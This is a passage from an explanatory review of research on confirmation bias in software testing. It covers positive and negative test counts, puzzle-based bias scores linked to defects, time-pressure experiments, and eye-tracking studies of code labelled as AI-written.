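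| Defects per positive test | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Defects per negative test | 5.3 | 6.7 |

The group using equivalence partitioning detected 878 defects and the other group 745, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The technique was meant to correct the balance between positive and negative tests, but negative tests made up 47 per cent of the total in both groups. If the difference in defects was not due to chance, it came from better-chosen tests, since the equivalence partitioning group wrote slightly fewer negative tests.

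The ordinary group's 47 per cent negative tests is surprising. Without the remedy, these students wrote almost as many negative tests as positive ones, while the 2011 students had written twice as many positive tests as negative ones on the same kind of task. Čaušević's doctoral thesis, *Quality of Test Design in Test Driven Development* (2013), gives an average of about 70 per cent positive and 30 per cent negative tests across the research programme, though the proportions varied a good deal. Because the comparison group showed so little bias, the study was a poor trial of a cure for it.

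### Where test ideas come from

It helps to know where programmers get test ideas when they don't use equivalence partitioning. For *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021) recorded 13 developers thinking aloud as they tested short text-handling functions from a well-known open-source library. The functions already existed, so this was not test-driven development. The 13 were probably keener on testing than most developers, since they were the only ones who finished of the 94 who signed up.

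The researchers noted 32 moments when a developer clearly took a test idea from the code's structure, 22 when it came from the developer's own mental model of the program, and only 10 when it came from the documentation. In the talk-aloud study by Leventhal and colleagues, testers' hypotheses had seemed to come from the specification, but these developers had the code in front of them and relied on it heavily. Someone who works through code branch by branch will think of tests for the checks it contains, but may not notice a check that is missing.

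The developers usually began with simple, ordinary cases, but 11 of the 13 also considered boundary or exceptional cases, and the researchers counted 48 moments when someone did so. One developer chose not to test extreme integers, preferring to wait and see whether they caused trouble in production. This developer had thought of the case and judged, rightly or wrongly, that testing it was not worth the effort.

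More worryingly, when unsure of the right answer, seven of the 13 developers ran the function and accepted its output without checking the documentation. One reacted to a failed test by saying, "Oh, this is what the method should return." If the function is wrong, a developer who does this writes the fault into the test as the expected answer, and the test will fail when someone corrects the code. Of the 72 developers who answered a follow-up survey, 63 per cent said they rarely or never take a program's behaviour as correct when the documentation doesn't cover the case. Either the survey respondents differ from the developers in the recordings, or developers do this more often than they realise.

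Test-driven development has an advantage because a programmer who writes the test first has no program output to copy as the expected answer. She can still get that answer wrong.

### Tests that fail correct programs

One of the developers in the recordings never worked out why his test was failing and wrongly decided that the library function had a bug. *The Significance of Positive Verification in Unit Test Assessment* (Buffardi and Valdivia, 2019) studied this kind of mistake in 48 software engineering students. The students wrote programs and tests for a tic-tac-toe board, then for another game in a quiz, and the researchers ran each student's tests on every student's program. A perfect set of tests would pass all the correct programs and fail all the faulty ones.

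In the quiz, the students' average test set failed 82 per cent of the faulty programs but passed only 62 per cent of the correct ones. Across both tasks, the test sets fell into three clusters. One did reasonably well, passing 82 per cent of correct programs and failing 84 per cent of faulty ones. Another passed nearly everything, including three-quarters of the faulty programs. The third failed 96 per cent of the faulty programs but passed only 3 per cent of the correct ones.

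Students in the first cluster also wrote the best programs, which passed an average of 94 per cent of the instructor's tests. The average was 77 per cent for students whose tests passed too much and 73 per cent for those whose tests failed too much, and these two groups did not differ significantly. Weak students might do everything badly, so the researchers ran a second study that compared each of 39 students' work on separate functions. Most students tested some functions better than others, and the link between accurate tests and correct code held within individual students' work.

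A single wrong test makes a test set reject every correct program. In the 2011 bowling experiment, students wrote 224 tests, an average of 16 each, and the researchers threw out seven, or about 3 per cent. If wrong tests occur independently at that rate, a set of 16 has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one. Negative tests may be more likely to be wrong, because the tester often has to work out the right answer without help from the specification.

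A programmer who trusts a wrong test may spend hours looking for a fault that doesn't exist, or break correct code to satisfy the test. In test-driven development, she may get no warning that the test is wrong. If she believes that no century year is a leap year, she will write a test that expects "no" for 2000, watch it fail on a function that only checks divisibility by 4, and change the code until it passes.

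## Measuring confirmation bias in developers and comparing it with defects

A count of positive and negative tests can't show why a tester chose them. Gul Calikli and Ayse Bener, software researchers in Istanbul and Toronto, instead gave developers and testers reasoning puzzles, scored the answers for confirmation bias, and compared the scores with defects in the code those people had worked on. Their studies appeared between 2010 and 2015 and drew mostly on Turkish companies.

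### The two puzzles

One part of the confirmation bias test is Wason's 2-4-6 task, which each participant does alone with an examiner. The other is a written test based on Wason's selection task. In this task, four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show D, K, 3 and 7. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

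The answer is D and 7, though people often choose D and 3. The D breaks the rule if its other side isn't a 3, and the 7 breaks it if its other side is a D. The 3 can't break the rule, because the rule allows a 3 to appear with other letters.

Calikli, Bener and colleagues (2013) give a software equivalent in *Towards a Metric Suite Proposal to Quantify Confirmation Biases of Developers*. A pointer is a stored memory address, and a program that follows an empty ("null") pointer may crash. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that whenever her code follows a pointer, it has checked that the pointer isn't null.

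| Card | Equivalent part of the program | Can it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Code that follows a pointer | Yes, if it made no check |
| K | Code that doesn't follow a pointer | No |
| 3 | Code that checks for null | No |
| 7 | Code that makes no check | Yes, if it follows a pointer |

A developer who searches for null checks and confirms that each one guards a pointer is making the same mistake as someone who turns over the 3 in Wason's selection task. She could inspect every null check and still miss the line that crashes, because that line uses a pointer without one.

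The written test included abstract items like the card puzzle, items about everyday situations and items about software. In Calikli and Bener (2013), *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*, groups of developers picked exactly the right cards in 7 to 21 per cent of their answers to abstract items, but in 73 to 90 per cent for everyday ones. The same people could look for a counterexample when the setting was familiar, so a wrong answer about D and 3 is weak evidence that someone is generally reluctant to look for one.

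People who choose D and 3 may be picking the two cards the rule mentions rather than trying to confirm it. To separate these explanations, the researchers also used negated versions of the rule. Under the original rule, someone who picks the 7 is looking for a violation. If the rule instead says that a card with a D does not have a 3, the 7 can only agree with it, so picking it counts as verifying. Neither rule mentions a 7, so matching cards to the rule's wording can't explain either choice. The researchers used such answers to class people as falsifiers, verifiers or matchers, though many fitted none of these groups.

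### Turning answers into a score

From the 2-4-6 task, the researchers took measures such as Wason's ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets and the number of rules a person announced in a row without trying another set. From the written test they took the share of correct answers and the kinds of mistakes. In their 2015 paper, Calikli and Bener combined 17 or so of these into one score. They scaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, calculated how far a person was from the ideal on all of them together, and divided by the greatest possible distance. Take just two measures, one with an ideal of 0 and the other with an ideal of 1. Someone with 0.75 on the first and 0.9 on the second gets

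bias score = √(0.75² + 0.1²) / √2 ≈ 0.54,

where 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible. (The paper prints 0.66 for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The choice of ideal is questionable. The ideal for Wason's ratio is the highest value anyone had achieved, so a person scores better the more her sets conflict with her own ideas. Yet in 2013 the same researchers wrote that a developer should start with positive tests and then move to negative ones, and that elimination alone won't find the rule. The score also doesn't account for Klayman and Ha's point that the better kind of test depends on how the hypothesis is wrong.

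The score also mixes inclination with ability. The 2013 paper extends confirmation bias to include "incompetency to apply strategies to try to fail software code". A developer who wants to break her program but doesn't know how is therefore biased by this definition, though not necessarily by McKenzie's, which requires overconfidence.

### Experience, jobs and companies

The 2015 study covered 156 people from seven companies and 18 doctoral students in computer engineering. Scores did not differ significantly by years of experience in development or testing, degree subject or level, company size, or development method, including test-driven development.

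Job title made a difference to bias scores only because the analysis counted "researcher", meaning the doctoral students, as a job. Developers, testers and analysts did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.16). The doctoral students had lower scores than everyone else, which accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The paper's table gives this figure as 0.84 instead of 0.084.

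Calikli and Bener conclude that training in logic and hypothesis testing lowers confirmation bias, and they advise companies to provide it, but they didn't train anyone. Doctoral students may have been better at puzzles like the selection task before they enrolled, and they don't face release deadlines. A course on mathematical proof would also teach them how to solve the selection task, whether or not it changed how they test software.

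Earlier studies make the findings on experience and company size less clear. Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, tested 28 graduate students and 36 employees of a telecommunications company. Students with more industry experience scored 83 per cent on the software items, against 72 per cent for the other students, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the abstract items. Experience may therefore help people reason about software without helping them solve abstract problems.

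In *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010) compared the telecommunications company with three smaller firms. The telecommunications staff had significantly higher ratios of conflicting to agreeing sets, although the two groups did equally well on abstract items. The 2015 paper found no effect of company size and describes the 2010 study as finding none either. The 2010 study included only one large company, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of anything else unusual about that company.

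In 2010, Calikli and Bener suggested, on very little evidence, that companies give testers regular breaks from routine, as airlines do with jet pilots. They based this on experienced students who no longer worked in software, who seemed less biased than those who still did. None of the differences between these small groups was statistically significant, and the two that came closest favoured the students who were still working.

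The evidence on company culture is more interesting, though it comes from only three teams. According to the 2015 paper, developers on two of the teams had better bias scores than developers on the third. In interviews, the researchers learned that the two better-scoring teams routinely ran negative tests, while the third seems to have run only positive ones (the paper's wording confuses two of the teams). In the 2013 figures, 3 and 7 per cent of the better-scoring teams' files had defects, compared with 11 per cent of the third team's. But if a team's routine determines which tests its members run, the routine could explain the difference in defects even if individual bias had no effect.

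### Linking the scores to defects

The main comparison with defects is Calikli and Bener's 2013 study, which covered 43 developers on five projects at two companies. When testing revealed a defect in a file, the researchers attributed it to everyone who had created or changed that file before testing began. Most files had been worked on by several people, so the researchers compared groups instead of individuals. A group's defect rate was the share of its files that had defects. For each bias measure, they gave the group the value of its most biased member, on the theory that a group performs only as well as its weakest member.

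| Measure | Correlation with the group's defect rate |
|---|---|
| Abstract items answered with no sign of looking for violations | 0.54 |
| Average number of rules announced in a row without a test | 0.53 |
| Ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets | −0.25 |
| Score on abstract items | −0.24 |
| Score on everyday items | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Score on software items | 0.04 (not significant) |
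| Rules announced per minute | −0.45 |

The largest of these correlations, 0.54, corresponds to about 29 per cent of the variation in defect rates, and Wason's ratio to about 6 per cent. The negative sign in the last row means that groups whose members announced rules faster had fewer defects. The researchers say this result supports their argument that people who rush to announce rules also rush their testing, but it contradicts that argument unless the sign is a misprint.

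The software items are a bigger problem because scores on them didn't predict defects at all. If poor reasoning about tests causes defects, these scores should predict them at least as well as scores on a puzzle about letters and numbers. Calikli and Bener explain that most developers got the software items right, so the scores varied too little to distinguish groups. That is possible, but in their 2010 study different subgroups of the telecommunications staff averaged between 46 and 65 per cent on such items, which is low enough for groups to differ.

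The 2010 study reported a stronger association. In one project at the telecommunications company, a statistical model based on several bias measures explained about 42 per cent of the variation in defect rates across 124 groups of developers. Calikli and colleagues describe what appears to be the same project, but say they could test only five of the developers in its change history. Five people can form at most 31 different groups, so either the two papers counted differently or many of the 124 groups included people without scores.

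Those five developers are the only ones whose individual defect rates the studies report.

| Developer | Share of files with defects | Ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gave up on the 2-4-6 task) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The researchers emphasise that the developer who gave up had the most defects. But on Wason's ratio, where a higher value is supposed to mean less bias, the two best scorers had more defects than the two worst. Five people are too few to settle the question, as the researchers partly concede by asking for more data, but these figures don't support their conclusion that bias and defects are directly correlated.

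### Other explanations for the correlation

The 2013 correlations have p-values as low as 4 × 10⁻²³, but the real uncertainty is much greater than these suggest because the groups were not independent. Working backwards from the p-values gives about 290 groups, all drawn from 43 developers, and one developer with a bad score could set the value for every group he belonged to.

Taking the most biased member's value also makes larger groups look more biased. Suppose each developer's bias is a random number between 0 and 1. The expected highest value in a group of n people is n / (n + 1), which is 0.5 for someone working alone and 0.8 for a group of four. If files that many people have changed also tend to have more defects, bias and defects will be correlated even if bias has no effect on defects. Calikli and Bener cite earlier studies in which the number of developers did little to help predict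 defects, so group size may not explain much of the correlation. Still, in one of their projects, more than half of the bias measures had correlations of at least 0.70 with measures of how the files had changed.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which files were defective. Using only bias measures, it caught 60 to 93 per cent of defective files and wrongly flagged 15 to 38 per cent of the others, performing about as well as models that used the code's complexity or change history. In the largest project, only 7 per cent of 3,199 files had defects, so fewer than one in five flagged files was defective.

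This result doesn't show that bias matters, because the bias measures also indicate who wrote each file. One project had four developers, who could form at most 15 groups, and every file by the same group had identical bias values. The researchers trained the model on some of a project's files and tested it on the rest, so it could learn that a certain group's files were often defective. Other traits that differ between developers, even ones unrelated to bias, might have predicted defects just as well. A better test would predict defects in code by developers whose work wasn't in the training data.

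Managers may also give the hardest code to particular people, which matters especially for the findings on testers. In the 2010 project, testers who reported more bugs than average also let more defects through to customers (the correlation was 0.82), and none of them was a falsifier. Calikli and Bener see this as a sign that biased testers miss defects, but acknowledge that these testers may have had more defective code to test. If one tester finds 90 of 100 bugs and another finds 18 of 20, both miss a tenth, but the first reports and misses five times as many. The studies report totals, not the share of bugs each tester missed.

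### Puzzles and real testing

Calikli and Bener argue that the 2-4-6 task resembles testing a program against its specification. Both involve choosing a few cases from an unlimited number. But a tester usually has a specification to consult, whereas Wason's participants had to come up with the rule they were testing. *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, a report on a field study, objects more generally that laboratory findings of bias don't show how it affects developers' everyday behaviour.

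These studies compared puzzle scores with defects but didn't record which tests people ran. In 2015 the researchers still listed observing developers at work as a future project. The link that Hegde found between low bias and better testing comes closer to filling this gap, but general reasoning ability could explain it. Calikli and Bener mention an older study of 38 people that linked performance on the selection task to intelligence, and they propose comparing their scores with IQ.

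To show that bias causes defects, researchers would need to reduce it in a randomly chosen group of developers and see whether their code then had fewer defects. Until they have shown this, it would be a mistake for companies to use the test to assess employees and hire new ones, as Calikli and Bener suggest they could, because they might reject good testers who do badly on its card puzzles.

### Bias in oneself and in others

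Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm surveyed 60 practitioners for *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, recruiting them through industry mailing lists and contacts in Sweden and Germany. Eighty-seven per cent agreed that prior beliefs and biases are a cause for concern in testing, and 70 per cent agreed that such biases influence their own judgments when they test.

The researchers conclude that people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. This fits earlier research, but the two percentages don't establish it. The first question was whether bias is a concern in testing, not whether colleagues are biased. Someone could consistently say that bias affects her own work but isn't a concern, or that it is a serious concern but doesn't affect her. It would be fairer to ask respondents the same question about themselves and about a typical colleague.

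The practitioners also estimated what share of their test cases were negative, meaning tests that use the system in unintended ways. Fifty-eight per cent put the share below a quarter, as did 72 per cent of testers and quality-assurance staff. These estimates were made from memory, but they are broadly in line with the four-to-one ratio from the 1990s.

Enoiu and colleagues then watched 12 people try to work out the hidden rule in a dice game. All of them heard a presentation on cognitive biases beforehand, and some also practised on a version of Wason's number task. The researchers saw confirmation bias both with and without the practice, and could not tell whether it had helped. The participants had doctorates in fields related to software engineering or were working towards them, much like the group with the best scores in Calikli and Bener's studies. They still defended their early guesses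 against the results, and one said of a test, "It should pass."

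## Time pressure and tests that follow the specification

A puzzle score is a poor substitute for looking at the tests people write. Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2018), in *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, counted tests, as researchers had done in the 1990s, but sorted them differently and gave half of the participants a tight deadline. Psychologists had found that criminal investigators under time pressure stuck to their first beliefs and were less affected by later evidence. If deadlines affect testers in the same way, testers will question the code least just before a release, when there is little time left to fix anything.

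### Consistent and inconsistent tests

Salman and colleagues call a test case consistent if it checks behaviour that the specification states, and inconsistent if it checks behaviour or input that the specification leaves unstated. Their example is a phone number field. If the specification states that the field does not accept letters, a test that types letters into it is consistent, even though letters are invalid input, because the tester is checking something she has just read. If the specification states only that the field accepts digits, a test of whether it also accepts the plus sign used in international numbers is inconsistent, because the tester had to think of that case herself.

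They introduced the new terms because earlier researchers had used "positive" and "negative" in conflicting ways.

| Test of the phone-number field | Leventhal and colleagues | Čaušević and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, which the specification allows | positive | positive | consistent |
| Letters, which the specification rules out | negative | positive | consistent |
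| Letters, which the specification doesn't mention | negative | negative | inconsistent |
| A plus sign, which the field should accept but the specification doesn't mention | positive | negative | inconsistent |

Leventhal and colleagues classified tests by whether the input was valid, while the other two groups classified them by whether the specification covers the input. This difference affects the 1990s finding that fuller specifications reduce positive test bias. Once a specification covers letters, a test with letters counts as consistent with it, so some of that reduction might disappear under the other two groups' definition.

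Salman and colleagues thought their definition might give the same results as Čaušević's, except that theirs also counts "outside-of-the-box" thinking as inconsistent. That makes sorting partly a matter of judgment. Two of the researchers independently sorted 108 tests as consistent, inconsistent or unusable. Their agreement score was 0.66, which means they agreed on about 77 per cent. They discussed the disagreements, and one of them then sorted all the tests.

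The new terms describe a tester's aim no better than the old ones. One participant tested whether the application could connect to the website that supplies its music data. The connection wasn't in the specification, so the test counted as inconsistent, though the participant presumably expected it to pass. A tester who types letters into a field that should refuse them may be trying hard to break it, but that test counts as confirmatory.

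### The Oulu experiment

The participants were 43 first-year master's students taking a course on software quality and testing at the University of Oulu in Finland in 2015. More than 80 per cent had less than six months' testing experience. The students had to design tests for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists based on the one now playing, lists their upcoming concerts and plans a trip to the concerts.

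The students received a screenshot and a specification, which described the required behaviour but included less about what should happen otherwise. They wrote their tests on paper, giving a description, an input or starting condition, and an expected result for each. Nobody ran any tests, because the researchers wanted to study how people think of tests and were concerned that a student who found a fault would start looking for others like it.

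As the students arrived, the researchers sent them alternately to two rooms. Those in one room had 30 minutes and those in the other had 60. (Five postgraduates in a trial run had taken 45 minutes on average.) The experimenter reminded the 30-minute group three times how much time was left, starting at the halfway point, and gave the other group no reminders.

The researchers discarded 14 of the 385 tests because they were wrong, contradicted the specification or repeated another test. The 14 included all three tests written by one student in the 30-minute group, which left 371 tests from 42 students, 21 in each group.

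### Scoring the balance

The four-to-one ratio from the 1990s had no benchmark, because nobody had worked out how many tests of each kind were possible. Salman and colleagues tried to supply one. They listed every test they could think of, which gave 18 consistent and 37 inconsistent ones, and then added 13 inconsistent tests that only the students had thought of. Each student's score was

z = c/C − ic/IC,

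where c and ic are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student wrote, C is 18 and IC is 50. A score of +1 means that the student wrote every consistent test and no inconsistent ones. A score of 0 is supposed to mean no bias.

A student who writes six consistent and six inconsistent tests scores 6/18 − 6/50, or about 0.21, which counts as biased although the numbers are equal. To score 0, she would have to write about 2.8 inconsistent tests for every consistent one. That ratio is right only if every test on the list is equally worth writing, and most teams would rather know that the application recommends artists at all than how it handles one more case the specification left out.

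Some other imaginary students show how the score behaves.

| Consistent tests | Inconsistent tests | z |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.53 |

The student who wrote fifteen tests of each kind checked most of the specification and tried fifteen things outside it, yet she scores three times as high for bias as the student who wrote only three obvious tests.

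The score also depends on the length of the list of inconsistent tests. With the original 37, the student who wrote six of each kind would have scored 0.17. Her classmates' ideas lengthened the list, which made her look more biased. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list would favour a finding of bias. The list could be extended indefinitely, and as it grows, the second term of the formula shrinks towards zero. The score then measures only how much of the specified behaviour a student covered, although testers ought to cover it.

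### What the students wrote

All 42 students scored above 0, and the lowest score was 0.06. This means little by itself, because a student could write twice as many inconsistent tests as consistent ones and still score above 0.

The plain counts are better evidence. Students wrote far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones, with an effect size of about 0.6. The formula the researchers seem to have used could give at most about 0.62 here, and only if every student wrote more consistent tests than inconsistent ones. A few students wrote almost equal numbers of each, while others wrote no inconsistent tests.

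The students had also attended lectures that always taught and encouraged them to think of inconsistent tests, so they knew that such tests existed and that their teachers valued them. The only example on the answer sheet was a consistent test, which was a weaker influence in the other direction. The researchers doubt that the example mattered, but they didn't run the experiment without it.

It is harder to say why the students wrote so few inconsistent tests. They averaged fewer than nine tests each, while the researchers' list had 18 consistent tests alone. A student who sensibly started with the specified behaviour would usually have stopped before covering it all. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because six students in the 60-minute group finished early, with between 6 and 15 tests each.

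Salman and colleagues suggest that the students were inexperienced, didn't know this kind of application and had no chance to enjoy finding a fault, all of which are reasons for running out of ideas. The students also had no working program in front of them, so they had little opportunity to become attached to a belief that it worked. The experiment is good evidence that novices mostly test what they have read about, even after teachers encourage them to do otherwise, but much weaker evidence that the students were protecting a belief.

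### The missing effect of time pressure

Students given 30 minutes felt more rushed than those given 60, with median ratings of 83 and 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the researchers detected no difference in the kinds of tests the two groups wrote (p = 0.10 for the two counts taken together).

The 60-minute group wrote 197 tests and the 30-minute group 174. Of the 23 extra tests, 21 were consistent and two were inconsistent. With twice the time, students therefore wrote about one more test each, nearly always of specified behaviour. As a result, their bias scores were 0.36 standard deviations higher, although the researchers had predicted lower scores. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

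The bias score, z, makes an effect of time pressure hard to see. Each additional consistent test raises z by 0.056, while each additional inconsistent test lowers it by only 0.02. Students who used extra time to write equal numbers of both would therefore look more biased. If a deadline makes people write fewer tests of every kind, the score will tend to fall, even if they drop inconsistent tests somewhat more readily.

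The experiment also had only 21 people in each group, so it would miss an effect of half a standard deviation about half the time. The students wrote so few inconsistent tests under either condition that a deadline could not have reduced the number much. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a real effect and ask for replications with larger samples.

Time pressure did reduce how much the students covered. *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing* (Salman and Turhan, 2018) combined the 2015 class with another that did the same task in 2016, giving 87 students. Those with less time identified a significantly smaller share of the possible tests but rated their own performance about as highly as the others did. Actual and perceived performance were negatively correlated, so students who covered less tended to think they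 had done better.

This is closer to the overconfidence that McKenzie requires for confirmation bias than a count of tests is. Still, being satisfied with one's work on an exercise is different from being too sure that a program is right, and these students had no program to be sure about. But a tester who covers less under a deadline and feels just as successful won't warn her team that the program needs more testing.

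Other experiments on deadlines have had mixed results. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes one in which people testing software by hand found fewer defects under time pressure but worked more efficiently. In another, on reviewing requirements and developing test cases, time pressure improved efficiency without statistically significant harm to defect detection or test quality. These studies measured how much people found or how well they worked, so they don't show whether a deadline makes testers more confirmatory.

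### The replications

In *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023), Salman, Turhan and colleagues reported three replications, one internal and two external, and analysed them together with the Oulu experiment. Testers again favoured consistent tests. This time, the joint analysis found that time pressure significantly increased the bias. Results differed between sites, but none of the site-specific variables the researchers examined explained the differences.

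A small experiment that finds no effect doesn't contradict a larger body of data that finds one, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain the difference here, because the first experiment's estimate was in the opposite direction. If time pressure raised z by 0.2 standard deviations everywhere, an experiment the size of the first would come out at least that far in the wrong direction only about 4 per cent of the time. If the four experiments had been equally large and used the same score, the three replications would have needed an average effect of about half a standard deviation to outweigh the original and make the joint result significant.

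It seems more likely that the effect varies from site to site. The joint result is a better estimate of the average effect of time pressure than the null result is, but it is less useful for predicting the effect on a particular team, because nobody yet knows why the sites differed.

### Why working testers confirm or disconfirm

Interviews with working testers suggest how a deadline could have this effect. For *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 testers and used grounded theory, building an explanation from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. They identified 20 factors that lead to confirmatory or disconfirmatory testing and sorted them into nine categories, of which experience and time were the most important.

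Experience encouraged testers to go beyond the specification and determined which behaviour came first when other factors were at work. Time pressure encouraged confirmatory testing and added to the confirmatory effect of factors in other categories. According to the University of Oulu's summary of Salman's thesis, testers under time pressure "compromise on testing the code to reveal errors".

The order of testing may matter a lot. Suppose a tester plans eight consistent tests followed by four inconsistent ones, but has time for only nine. The ratio of consistent to inconsistent tests rises from two to one to eight to one, even though she is no more inclined to believe the program is correct. If she had instead run one inconsistent test after every two consistent ones, she would have finished six consistent tests and three inconsistent ones by the same deadline. This would also help explain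 the first Oulu result, since students who never planned many inconsistent tests had few to cut.

The interviews can't show how large any of these influences are, and people don't always know why they chose a test. All 12 testers also worked in one context, where dedicated teams handled the higher levels of testing. Salman and colleagues say their results don't cover developers who test their own code, as developers do in most of the studies of test-driven development.

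Habit may also play a part. In the survey by Enoiu and colleagues, 21 of the 60 practitioners said they usually reuse the same test values, such as a user called "test", even when nothing requires it. A tester who does this repeats an old choice, perhaps one made when the program was different.

### What might help

After the first experiment, Salman and colleagues advised testers to watch for the bias in their own work and to cultivate a "disconfirmatory attitude". Their data give little reason to expect this advice to help much. The students were told in every lecture to think of inconsistent tests, and they still wrote mostly consistent ones. The experiment had no group without this encouragement for comparison, so the encouragement may have helped somewhat.

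The interview study's more practical suggestions include having other members of the project team review a set of tests, and dividing the design and running of tests among several testers, whose different perspectives may reveal more errors. Salman and Turhan describe an earlier experiment that gives the second idea some support, in which several testers under time pressure detected defects better than individual testers without that pressure. A manager with ten hours of testing time might therefore do better to give five people two hours each than to give one person all ten, provided that the five don't all test the same things.

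Asking testers to note why each test is worth running may also help, and a team could easily try it. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* describes an experiment on buying software in which people searched for information best when they were under time pressure and had to write down the reasoning behind their choice. Buying software is a different task from testing it, so the result may not carry over.

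The 2023 paper recommends automating consistent tests and concentrating manual testing on inconsistent ones. This makes sense if designing and running consistent tests takes time away from less obvious cases. Automation that only runs tests faster would not have helped the Oulu students, who spent all their time thinking of tests and never ran one. They lacked ideas. In *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, Salman, Waseem and colleagues (2025) have since proposed using language models to counter the bias.

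### When confirming does no harm

Salman and colleagues accept that confirmation bias does no harm when a tester confirms everything in a complete specification, which states all the required behaviour and what should happen in every other case. The tester shows confirmation bias by their definition, but she has left nothing unchecked. This limits what researchers can infer from any count of consistent tests.

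The leap-year function makes the difficulty plain. Suppose its specification gives a rule for each of the four valid classes and doesn't mention invalid input. Counting one possible test for each class, C is 4 and IC is 5. A tester who tries a year from each valid class and then types "banana" gets

z = 4/4 − 1/5 = 0.8,

which is close to the maximum for bias. Now someone adds a sentence to the specification stating that the program shows an error message for all other input. All nine classes are now specified, so C is 9, IC is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The tester has run the same five tests with the same thoughts in her head. A company that gets high scores from its testers may therefore have found a gap in its specifications.

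The concession holds only if the specification is also correct, and Salman and colleagues consider even complete specifications rare, especially for large systems. They think it is unrealistic to recommend that companies change how they write specifications, and conclude that confirmatory testing usually does harm in practice because it leaves essential but unspecified behaviour unchecked. That is plausible, but nobody ran a test in their experiment, so it couldn't measure the harm. The best evidence of harm is still the experiment at Infosys, where negative tests found most of the defects.

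## Eye-tracking studies of code labelled as machine-written

Programmers also check code by reading it, and a reviewer may approve a change without running any tests. The problems she finds then depend on where she looks and for how long. She often knows who wrote the code, and her opinion of the author may affect how closely she reads it. A provenance label shows whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. A reviewer who distrusts AI systems may study lines labelled as machine-written with extra care, while one who trusts them may skim. Reviewers can't reliably report where they looked, so a few researchers have labelled code and tracked people's eyes as they read it.

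### Fixations and saccades

An eye tracker records many times a second where on a screen someone is looking. When people read code, their eyes stop for a fraction of a second at one point and then jump to the next. The stops are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. People take in most of their information during fixations, so researchers measure attention by marking out areas of the screen, such as a single function, and adding up the fixations in each.

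Total fixation time measures how long someone looked at a piece of code, but not why. They may have been suspicious of the code, interested in it, or struggling to follow it.

Saccade length is harder to interpret. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, treat short saccades as a sign of detailed inspection and long ones as a sign of skimming. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, expected distrust of the author to make reviewers search less efficiently, and therefore with shorter saccades. If a label shortened reviewers' saccades, this could mean either more thorough review or less efficient search.

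### False labels on human-written code

AI-written code may differ from human-written code in style and in its mistakes, so comparing the two would mix the effect of the label with that of the code. Khojah and colleagues avoided this by using only human-written code and falsely labelling parts of it as AI-written. They took Python files from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to rule out AI-written code, and shortened them to about 77 lines each.

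The reviewers were 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four files and had up to ten minutes per file. The researchers asked them to imagine working at a company whose staff could use CodeForgeAI, a fictional internal chatbot, as long as they labelled the code it produced. Each label was a comment giving the tool's name, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The editor highlighted the label and the code under it.

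The experiment had a crossover design, in which every participant reviews some material with the label and some without it. There were eight sequences, with four people in each. Two of them looked like this:

| | First file | Second file | Third file | Fourth file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four participants | storage, labelled | temperature | sessions, labelled | utils |
| Four others | storage | temperature, labelled | sessions | utils, labelled |

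The other six sequences put the files in different orders. Overall, each file had labels for 16 participants and none for the other 16, and nobody saw the same file twice. The researchers could compare how long different people looked at identical code, and use each person's other reviews to adjust for their usual reading speed. Without that adjustment, a few slow readers who happened to get a file's labelled version could have made the labels seem to have an effect.

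Participants spent longer fixating on code when it had a label. The estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect, given the model) of 0.09 to 0.56. If the effect were the same for all code, the label would increase fixation time by about 39 per cent, with a plausible range of 9 to 75 per cent.

But the effect varied between the seven labelled pieces of code, which ranged from 2 to 25 lines. For the longest piece, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent. A six-line piece with nested conditions took about 15 seconds without the label and 5 seconds longer with it. For the simplest pieces there was little or no difference. The 60 per cent figure is the largest of seven imprecise estimates, and the largest of such a group tends to be too high.

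Khojah and colleagues conclude that the extra time grows with the complexity of the code. However, they didn't vary complexity separately from length, and seven pieces of code are a small sample for inferring a trend. One participant, a game developer, offered a plausible explanation for such a trend. This developer would assume that strangely complex code written by a person was probably that way for a reason, but would immediately find the same complexity odd in AI-written code.

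However, the label contained more than the author's identity. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and comparing code with a description of what it should do takes time regardless of who wrote it. Highlighting also attracts attention. To isolate the effect of believing that an AI system wrote the code, the researchers would have needed another version with the same highlighting and a similar note from a human author.

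### The same saccades and the same criteria

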